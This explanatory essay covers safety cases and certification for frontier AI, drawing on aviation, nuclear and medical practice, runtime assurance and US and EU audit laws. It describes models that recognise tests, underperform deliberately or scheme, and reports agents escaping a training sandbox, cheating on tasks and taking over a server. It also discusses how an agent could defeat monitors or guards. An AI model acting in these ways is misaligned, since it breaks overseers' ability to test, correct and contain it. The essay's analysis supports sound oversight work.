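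A reviewer can see the hole only if the engineers drew Goal 3. Without that goal, the diagram would look finished. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety cases on similar grounds. The template links the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack to evidence with no argument in between.

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. British law has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992, and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. According to 2014 figures cited by Feakins and colleagues, three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Wide use does not prove that the method works, since the Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 also had a safety case.

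Safety cases are used in regulation where the authorities set a goal and the owner argues that the system meets it. This suits a new technology, because nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. But it also lets the owner choose the argument, which is a considerable advantage when the owner knows far more about the system than the regulator does.

### Four arguments for advanced AI

Serious work on safety cases for frontier AI began in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper uses "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable, so somebody still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

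Earlier that year, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues had sorted the possible explanations into four types in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. Their paper covers catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** the system might be able to cause one, but the measures around it would prevent this.
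- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause a catastrophe despite those measures, but it would not do so.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to begin with inability arguments and move to the later ones as their systems became more capable. In cybersecurity, inability arguments already fail for the strongest models. After GPT-6 Astra's results in the Zero Energy test, a developer could no longer argue that the model was unable to break into a well-defended network.

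Evaluation awareness weakens trustworthiness arguments most, because their evidence is good behaviour, which a model can produce when it detects a test. It also weakens inability arguments, since a model can fail a test on purpose. Control arguments are less affected. Engineers can order a model to attack the barriers as hard as it can, and a successful attack shows that the barriers can be breached, whether or not the model detected the test. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the model may have been holding back. Deference arguments don't remove the problem, because somebody then needs a safety case for the advisers.

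Anthropic addressed this difficulty in 2024, when it sketched parts of three safety cases for a hypothetical future model. In its scenario, the developers could not rule out that the model could deliberately underperform in tests of its abilities or undermine their monitoring. Anthropic therefore based the sketches instead on the model's internal workings, controls on what it could do, and whether its training had given it any reason to sabotage its developers. Each sketch was a plan for an argument, and most of the evidence did not exist yet.

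Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere have since produced more detailed templates for particular arguments, including that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities and that a possibly hostile model can be controlled. Feakins and colleagues report that none of the work on AI safety cases they cite had been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves too quickly.

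### Safety over the whole life of a model

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, think most of this work starts too late because it assesses whether a finished model is safe to release. In aerospace, they argue, an engine is safe to use because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and testing it against bird strikes is only one step in the argument. AI safety cases, by contrast, tend to treat a model as safe because its developers looked for problems at the end of development and did not find any.

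If a safety case rests on tests of the finished model, those tests limit how strong its conclusion can be. By the rule of three, n independent tests without a failure support only the conclusion, at about 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n, which is a loose bound for rare and serious events. To the extent that aircraft engineers avoid this limit, they do so by giving reasons why the failure should not happen.

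Some of the researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise have considered stages before deployment. Clymer and colleagues confined their framework to a "deployment window", but said that developers could adapt it to decisions about continuing training. A 2025 paper from the UK AI Security Institute discusses a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object to the separation because choices made in pretraining affect which safeguards the model will need years later. They also criticise the paper for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture are relevant only to less capable systems, because they think culture matters more as capability rises.

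OpenAI's decision to continue its evaluation after the first alert in June 2026 supports the view that an organization's culture affects safety. The decision would have been at least as important with a more capable model.

Feakins and colleagues illustrated their approach with a GSN diagram for a frontier model. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that are two hazardous events: the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. They admit that deceptive alignment is less clearly defined. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and each control needs its own evidence.

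The example is clearly better structured, but its evidence on deceptive alignment is no stronger than before because it draws on existing research. For instance, Feakins and colleagues cite the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, which found that deliberative alignment, or training in how to reason about safety rules, cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The study could not rule out that part of this improvement came from models recognising the tests. A developer who accepted the remaining 1 per cent as residual risk would therefore be accepting a figure that might be much higher outside the laboratory.

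Evidence from training is valuable here because a model cannot change it by behaving well in a test. An assessment that Apollo Research began planning with OpenAI in November 2026 makes use of this. According to the AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
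2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not lead the models to attempt subversion.
3. The models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. If a model did attempt it, monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Claim 1 concerns how OpenAI made the models, which is where Feakins and colleagues want developers to look. An investigator can also check this in the records. For example, the July tasks, which may have been unsolvable, had given the agents a reason to cheat. Claims 2 and 3 depend heavily on claim 4. If a model can plan without leaving any trace in its reasoning, the absence of observed subversion attempts is weak evidence that it hasn't made any.

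### Building a case around an opaque part

Even a developer that follows a model through its whole life cannot write the entire safety case, because the developer does not know everywhere customers will use the model. The US Federal Aviation Administration deals with a similar problem by certifying aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that hazards lie in a system's surroundings, so it makes little sense to call a component safe before anyone knows what system it will be part of.

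The software company therefore has to write its own safety case for an agent that changes its search page. The model's developer can help by providing evidence for general claims about the model that customers can use in their own cases. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which claims customers would find most useful. For a coding agent, a useful claim might be about how often the model exceeds its instructions when given a specified set of tools.

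Aircraft engineers verify software largely by knowing how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom possible for behaviour a model has learned. When engineers cannot be confident in one component, they add another to compensate, such as a simple guard that checks the first one's output while it runs. The AI companies' frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined in 2024 did not mention this approach. The companies relied on weak forms of assurance, such as red teaming, and fixed problems by adjusting the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

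A guard could work like the protection systems in nuclear plants, which keep pressure, temperature and flow within fixed limits without having to track in detail what is happening in the reactor core. The software company could write a program, short enough for engineers to read every line in an hour, that rejects any merge affecting files outside the search page.

A guard like this greatly reduces what the company has to prove about the agent. Suppose the company wants fewer than one merge in 10 million to damage something outside the search page. Showing this by testing the agent alone would take 30 million trials without such damage. If a guard misses one forbidden merge in 1,000, independently of what the agent does, the company only has to show that fewer than one in 10,000 of the agent's merges is forbidden, which would take 30,000 trials without a forbidden merge.

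That calculation depends heavily on independence, which might not hold if a capable agent searches for the guard's weak point. The guard also doesn't protect against harmful changes to the search page itself. But engineers can inspect the guard directly, and it applies the same rule whether or not the agent thinks it is in a test. *Design for validation* states the general principle that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that engineers cannot measure accurately. The share of tests that an agent secretly recognises is one such quantity.

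Bloomfield and Rushby still want a full safety case in addition to this, and a stricter kind than most AI researchers have in mind. They warn that critical systems require confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems do, and that applying more of the everyday methods does not make them rigorous enough. Their approach, Assurance 2.0, requires an argument strong enough that no credible doubt would overturn it, and explicit steps to counter biased judgement. Goal 3 in the coding agent's diagram would not meet that standard.

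### Should companies write risk reports instead?

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who took part in the review of the July incident, doubts that AI companies should write safety cases. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he argues that they should publish risk reports instead. A risk report gathers the evidence about how much catastrophic risk a company's AI poses, including test results, incidents and commitments the company has broken. It does not have to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

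He is concerned about bad "epistemic effects", a phrase Feakins and colleagues quote when discussing his argument. A team that has to produce an argument for safety before a launch will usually find one. If the team honestly estimates that the model carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster, and the company intends to release it anyway, the team can say so in a risk report, but having to make a safety case puts it under pressure to lower the estimate.

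Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's complaint is an old one. Safety engineers have long warned about "paper safety", and their remedy is to gather evidence about risk throughout development, so that the safety case reflects the evidence instead of replacing it. Feakins and colleagues think a properly done safety case would already contain what Greenblatt wants.

That is true of a good safety case, but his argument is about what companies will produce under pressure. The Nimrod's safety case supports his argument, since its writers assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The temptation to assume safety is probably greater with AI, because many of the relevant numbers are uncertain enough to support whichever conclusion the writer needs. But a risk report can describe an alarming danger without obliging anyone to act on it. A company could publish the risk report first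 and require a safety case only when it wants permission to proceed, which would at least let outsiders compare the two.

Clymer and colleagues proposed that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that the term originally meant a replacement for the safety case. They object mostly to the borrowed name and the proposal's lack of detail. Assigning someone to argue the other side still seems a sensible precaution against a one-sided safety case.

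### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models escaped an offline training environment, OpenAI published early guidelines for arguing that a training run is safe. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documents should be required before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers did not plan for.

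This is a fair description of the problem, and more modest than much of the earlier writing on AI safety cases. The guidelines also partly answer Feakins and colleagues, because they apply while the developer is still making the model. But they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out both internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

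According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a previously unknown security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run.

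That last provision gives the safety case a use beyond the launch meeting. Under the guidelines, the discovery in July that agents had taken over an internal server should have reopened the question of whether the sandbox could contain them at all.

The Indian Express reports that the guidelines also cover evaluation awareness: developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds above which a run cannot continue. These thresholds are useful only if the measurement stays accurate. The easiest way to get below one would be to train the model not to mention tests, which would lower measured awareness without changing actual awareness. OpenAI's advice that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning reduces this risk, because the grader then cannot reward the model for leaving tests out of its reasoning. Some risk remains, since training on the final answers may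 still affect how the model reasons.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines as far better than current practice, if OpenAI carries them out in full. He does not think following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of the remaining risks, because it cannot include the ones nobody has thought of. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a barrier stopped it or the model gave up. This change would be valuable and take little effort. If a barrier stops 99 of 100 attempts, a company that counts only successful ones records one incident instead of 100.

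By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. This would come closer to the continuous case that Feakins and colleagues want if each review builds on the previous one, but it would repeat the separation they object to if each team starts afresh.

Much also depends on whether people inside the company feel free to write a harsh dissent. Jasmine Wang, one of the three former employees behind the October letter, co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme until the company dismissed her. Korbak and colleagues write that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but an employee who shares that fear has a reason to write a mild dissent. An outsider would have less to lose but would need enough access to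 the training run to find flaws.

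## Certification

Whoever writes a safety case usually wants to use the system, so others have good reason to want a second opinion. Certification provides one, but buyers can easily think a certificate covers more than it does.

A *product* certificate covers a specific product, such as one design of aircraft. A *process* certificate covers how engineers develop products. For example, an assessor might confirm that a firm writes software by an approved method. A *management system* certificate covers how an organisation runs, including who is responsible for which risks and how it corrects its mistakes. An auditor can also hold a certificate, usually called accreditation, which confirms that it is competent and independent enough to judge others.

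The software company could obtain process and management certificates from an accredited auditor and still release a harmful change the same night. Only a product certificate would cover the coding agent itself, and no regulator yet issues a certificate for general-purpose language models comparable to the one an aircraft receives.

### How an aircraft gets its certificate

In the United States, the manufacturer first agrees with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on which rules the new aircraft has to meet. These include the standard rules and "special conditions" for any feature that the rule writers did not foresee. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, by calculation, laboratory test, flight test or inspection. Because the two sides settle this before most of the evidence exists, the manufacturer can't easily pick the tests it has already passed.

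Aircraft engineers work out what each failure could do. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, while one that significantly adds to the crew's workload may happen up to once in 100,000 hours. Testing can't show that software meets the first limit, so regulators rely mainly on how engineers developed it. The usual standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, and someone other than the developer has to check 30 of them. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, and trace the code back to the requirements. Nobody can trace any of the billions of numbers in a language model to a requirement.

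If the FAA is satisfied, it issues a type certificate for the design. The manufacturer must also show that its factory builds aircraft to that design, and each aircraft gets its own airworthiness certificate. After that, the manufacturer must report certain failures in service, and the FAA can order every owner to inspect, repair or ground the aircraft.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how reliably it has to work. For a function that acts at most once a year, such as the valve that shuts when a fuel tank is full, the level depends on the average probability of failure on demand. For one that acts more often or all the time, it depends on the rate of dangerous failures.

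| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the depot expects to overfill a tank once in ten years and will tolerate one spill in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail on at most one demand in 500, a probability of 0.002, so it needs SIL 2.

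The software company's monitor missed three of 40 planted actions, or 7.5 per cent, which would nominally put it in the SIL 1 band. An assessor would not accept that figure alone, because the sample is small and the standard also requires particular methods of specifying, writing and checking software at each level. It requires these methods because software errors are systematic, but they offer little guidance for a language model, which is what the monitor is. The standard's 2010 edition does list artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults, but recommends against it above SIL 1.

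### How regulators have admitted machine learning

Regulators have approved some products that rely on machine learning, generally by keeping the model unchanged and limiting the conditions in which it works and what it may do. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without needing a doctor to interpret them. The model did not change after approval, the photographs had to come from one type of camera, and the patients had to be adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the disease. If a photograph was usable, the software could only refer the patient to a specialist or recommend another test in a year.

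In a trial with 900 patients, IDx-DR caught about 87 per cent of those who needed a referral. The software may be better at this task than many family doctors, but the FDA could still judge the result because specialists had established which patients needed a referral.

The technical standards impose similar restrictions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a guidance document from January 2024, sorts AI by how it affects a safety function and by three classes of technology. Engineers can assess class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. Class III is technology for which they can't identify such methods, and the coding agent would presumably belong there. ISO and IEC were still drafting the successor, TS 22440, in 2025 and intend it to turn the guidance into requirements.

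ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on one standard for parts that malfunction and another for designs that work as intended but are inadequate, such as a camera that low sun can blind. A carmaker has to derive safety requirements for the AI, manage its training data as carefully as its code, argue that the result is safe and monitor it on the road. ISO publishes specifications of this kind provisionally and has to replace or withdraw them within six years.

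For aircraft, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint development process, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. They limited the first edition to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. That edition was still unpublished in November 2025, when the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) put its first detailed rules for trustworthy AI out to consultation. EASA's proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

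The coding agent fits none of this, because it accepts any text as input, may write any program and changes whenever its developer releases a new model. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists functional safety certification among the requirements for robots and self-driving cars that are absent from frameworks for purely digital AI.

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

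Engineers who can't certify a complex controller can sometimes certify a simpler system that takes over from it, an approach called runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to a simple, verified baseline controller if the complex one is about to make the machine unsafe. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight control software and a second controller based on the older 747's.

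The decision module has to act while the baseline controller can still rescue the machine. Suppose a driverless delivery van is travelling at speed *v* towards an obstacle at distance *d*. Its brakes slow it by *B*, and the complex controller can accelerate it by at most *A*. If the module checks the van every *τ* seconds, it can leave the complex controller in charge until the next check only if

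*vτ + ½Aτ² + (v + Aτ)²/(2B) < d*

The first two terms give the farthest the van could travel before the next check, and the last term gives its braking distance from the highest speed it could have reached by then. At 10 metres per second, with *A* = 2, *B* = 5 and ten checks a second, the left side comes to 1.01 + 10.40, or about 11.4 metres, so the module brakes when an obstacle comes closer than that.

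The calculation doesn't depend on how the complex controller makes its decisions, so a much simpler system, with almost no model of driving, can bound its behaviour. The van would stop in time whether the controller was a neural network, an impaired human driver or a hostile superintelligence, provided that the controller can affect only the accelerator and the steering can't bring a nearer obstacle into the van's path.

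The US Air Force uses the same idea to protect its pilots. Since 2014 it has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic system that compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. The system cannot fight, but it has saved several pilots, including some who had passed out. It intervenes only at almost the last moment, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

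Both examples have a safe state to reach and a boundary that engineers can write down. The van's safe state is a stop. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its baseline controller has to be good enough to keep it flying. The boundaries are distances and speeds, which instruments can measure.

The software company could use runtime assurance for some of its agent's hazards. In an earlier example, the agent dropped the check that a customer owns the support ticket they are opening. The company could put a small gateway in front of the ticket database that returns a ticket only to its owner. If the agent dropped the check again, a customer who requested someone else's ticket would see an error page. The boundary can be written in one line, and the error page is a safe state. The company would have to keep the gateway, the login system and any other route to the database out of the agent's reach.

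Other hazards have no such line. Nobody can write a short rule that separates harmful changes from harmless ones in general, or that detects when an agent's tests have become a little too lenient. Some harms, such as a data leak, also leave no safe state to return to.

A safe state can also stop being safe over time. Switching the agent off is safe while the engineers can run the website without it. If in two years the agent has written most of the code and nobody else understands it, switching the agent off may cause a serious outage, so the engineers will hesitate to do it.

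The van's controller also had no way to reprogram the brakes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal server. If an agent could take the same control of the decision module, the equation would no longer matter. Runtime assurance for a capable agent therefore depends as much on separating the agent from the decision module as on verification, and that separation is harder to prove on a computer network than in a van.

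### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalises this approach. It proposes that an AI system come with a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof may be probabilistic, for instance that the chance of a violation stays below one in 100,000. For the delivery van, the world model is the physics of braking, the specification is to stop short of the obstacle, and the proof is a few lines of algebra.

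Machine-checked proof is an attractive way to certify the work of an AI far more capable than its operators. The AI could design a control system for a power grid and prove that the system never overloads a line, and a checking program short enough for people to read could confirm the proof. The operators would not have to understand the design or trust the AI that produced it.

However, they would have to trust the world model and the specification. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that a proof applies only to a model, and that the dangers people worry about most involve things nobody can model well enough, such as human biology. The van illustrates the first objection. If a wet road halves the braking force, the van needs about 21.8 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle even though the proof for 11.4 metres contains no mistake.

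Computers are a more awkward example because engineers designed every part of them. The seL4 operating system kernel has had a machine-checked proof of correctness since 2009. The proof assumes that the processor works as its manual describes. In 2018, researchers published Meltdown, an attack that read protected memory through a side effect of how many processors worked. A capable AI looking for a way around a proof would look for side effects like this, which the proof's assumptions leave out.

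Defenders of the approach can reply that a world model needn't be exact if it is cautious. The van's engineers can assume the worst road surface they expect, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow a model to include uncertainty about its own accuracy. A van that always allows for ice will be slow, however. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help build the models, which would save a great deal of work. But if people can't check a model that the AI wrote, they face the same capability gap with the model that they faced with the design.

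The approach therefore seems most promising for narrow tasks in well-understood surroundings, including a good deal of ordinary software. Engineers could probably produce a proof for the ticket gateway today. A proof for an assistant that talks to millions of people would need a world model that includes those people.

### Certificates and duties for general-purpose AI

The best-known certification available to AI companies is for ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard published in December 2023. An auditor checks that the organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and fixes the problems it finds. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors.

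The certificate is useful evidence that somebody is in charge, which was one of the things Carlucci and colleagues could not establish from public documents. But the organisation largely chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor does not decide whether any model is safe, so two companies with the same certificate could release models of which one is far more dangerous than the other.

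Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, the developer doesn't need an independent certificate before release. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from 2025 are expected to use outside evaluators in many cases.

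### The American audit laws

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law applies to companies with revenue above $500 million (MS Law Group, *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, 2026), and the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

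LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the law as requiring developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor examines compliance, and so will hold each company partly to promises it wrote itself. This should catch a developer that ignores its own framework, but it also gives developers some reason to promise less.

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire these organizations to audit them. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a developer pay its auditor at market rates but forbids payment that depends on the result. If someone later sues over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

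That last provision is much weaker than the bill's original offer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a 2025 version that would have made a developer immune from civil claims if its AI had a certificate from an approved private body. The immunity would have given developers a strong reason to seek a certificate and an equally strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Without it, they have less reason to look for a lenient certifier, but also less reason to get certified. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors.

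In November, California published recommendations that would make verification compulsory. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) reports that the verifiers would get enough access to test the models and would send regulators their unredacted findings. These rules would be far closer to aircraft certification than anything now in force, but the legislature would have to pass them. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, plans to start work on them with legislators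 in January.

### Companies that write their own standards

Federal arrangements are voluntary. Six companies signed a one-page White House accord on 29 September 2026 that includes internal controls and external audits. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027.

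Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan their own body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reports that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. There was no sign of a launch by early December. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) adds that it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should keep their voluntary safety promises, and accredit auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would share that work with the federal testing centre, CAISI. They did not expect it to cover Meta or most developers of open models at first.

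The companies modelled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is an encouraging precedent in one respect, because an industry body can afford specialists whom a government agency might not attract. But most brokers have to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. The planned AI body would have no such supervisor. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that its enforcement powers remain unspecified.

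The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but the plan for it stalled in Washington. OpenAI's Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that industry standards should complement mandatory rules, not replace them. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". A body that writes the tests and accredits the testers could keep competitors out. The greater worry for safety is that its members could agree on a standard they already meet.

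| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | Must developers take part? | Who sets the requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yes, if large enough | The state and, through its framework, each developer |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 2028 | No | The state, for auditors only |
| California's recommendations | Proposal | Yes | The state |
| White House accord | Signed, with first deadlines close | No | Mostly the companies |
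| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | Undecided | The industry |

### When the applicant knows more than the certifier

Aviation regulators have long had to certify products that the manufacturer understands better than they do. The FAA handles this by delegating compliance checks to some of the manufacturer's employees. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

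Boeing first designed MCAS, the system that pushed the aircraft's nose down, to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of regulators later found that Boeing had given fragments of information about MCAS to FAA groups that were not in contact with one another, which made it hard for anyone there to recognise what the system might do. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided what training other pilots would need.

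Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. After the first, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came in March 2019. The certifier knew enough to act before the second crash, so its ignorance can't explain the whole disaster.

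Delegation also helped produce aviation's excellent safety record, and without the manufacturer's engineers, a certifier would need thousands of its own. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened it, requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and giving the FAA more control over who acts on its behalf.

AI evaluators depend on developers at least as heavily, for access to the model, computing power and often future work. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The same article describes a proposal to have state officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies could no longer choose their own. That would remove much of the pressure, and unredacted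 reports to the state would make it harder for developers to give a fragmented account, as Boeing did.

Neither measure helps with what the developer doesn't know. Somebody at Boeing knew that MCAS had become four times as powerful, and better rules could have forced the company to disclose it. But if a model has an ability that its developer's tests missed, no employee can disclose it. To guard against missed abilities, a certifier does better to ask for protections that don't depend on knowing the model well, such as a gateway whose code the certifier can inspect line by line.

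### After an update

A certificate applies to a particular design, so when the design changes, the certifier has to decide how much of the old evidence still holds. The FAA treated the 737 MAX as an amendment to a type certificate it had first issued in 1967, so Boeing did not have to meet every rule written since then. Amending a certificate avoids repeating tests on parts that haven't changed, such as a door. But it also creates a temptation to describe changes as small, and the expansion of MCAS, an automated flight-control function, looked like a small change.

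The FDA can approve updates to machine-learning devices in advance. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This would work for a company that wants to retrain an eye-disease detector on more photographs from the same camera, but it is poorly suited to a new language model because the developer can't list beforehand what the model will be able to do.

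Annual audits have a similar problem. If the software company replaces its agent's model four times a year, an auditor's findings about the January version may not appear until the company is running the October one. Those findings would be three versions out of date, although what the audit found about how the company manages risk would still be fairly current.

Runtime assurance handles updates better because the proof covers only the monitor and the baseline controller. The company can upgrade its agent without recertifying the ticket gateway, provided the new version has no more access than the old one. It should still have the new version attack the gateway before the upgrade, in case the old version failed to get around it only because it was less capable.

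## Risk categories the methods have not handled

The ticket gateway guards against a hazard that engineers can describe in one line. Many of the hazards that worry AI researchers are harder to describe, and safety engineers have made less progress with them. A fixed test makes it easier to see how much less. A hazard counts as handled if:

1. someone named it before it occurred
2. someone specified a barrier against it
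3. someone measured how well the barrier works
4. the evidence did not depend on the AI system's cooperation

The fourth condition rules out evidence that a system could produce by behaving well while people watch. The gateway could meet this condition because the engineers can test it without involving the coding agent. They know that a customer might read someone else's ticket, so they can send the gateway a million requests for other people's tickets and count how many get through.

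A category counts as partly handled if someone has tested a barrier against real models for some part of it. Researchers have described all seven categories below in print, so each meets the first condition at least in outline, but none meets all four.

| Category | Handled? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed aims | Partly | Training has reduced scheming in tests, but models may recognise the tests |
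| Harmful output that operators cannot recognise | No | Researchers have measured oversight mainly in games, with poor estimates against much stronger models |
| Capabilities unknown when the analysis was done | Partly | Engineers can test limits on access without knowing what a model can do, but the limits stop only harm that needs the forbidden access |
| Interaction among many agents | Partly | A developer can test the separation between its own agents, but not how they will behave among other people's |
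| Harm outside the developer's boundary | Partly | Researchers have tested the defences of a model company network, but most of the wider damage is a matter of estimates |
| Successors built largely by AI | No | Researchers have mapped how things could go wrong, but have not measured any barrier |
| Gradual loss of human influence | No | Nobody has specified a convincing barrier |

### Capabilities that nobody knew about

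A hazard analysis describes an AI system as the analysts understood it at the time. The model may already have an ability that no test revealed, or people may give it better tools a month later.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why general-purpose AI is a problem for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the standard way of quantifying the risk of rare disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of PRA, broke a reactor accident down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined the results. This method works if analysts can list the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI system than for a reactor.

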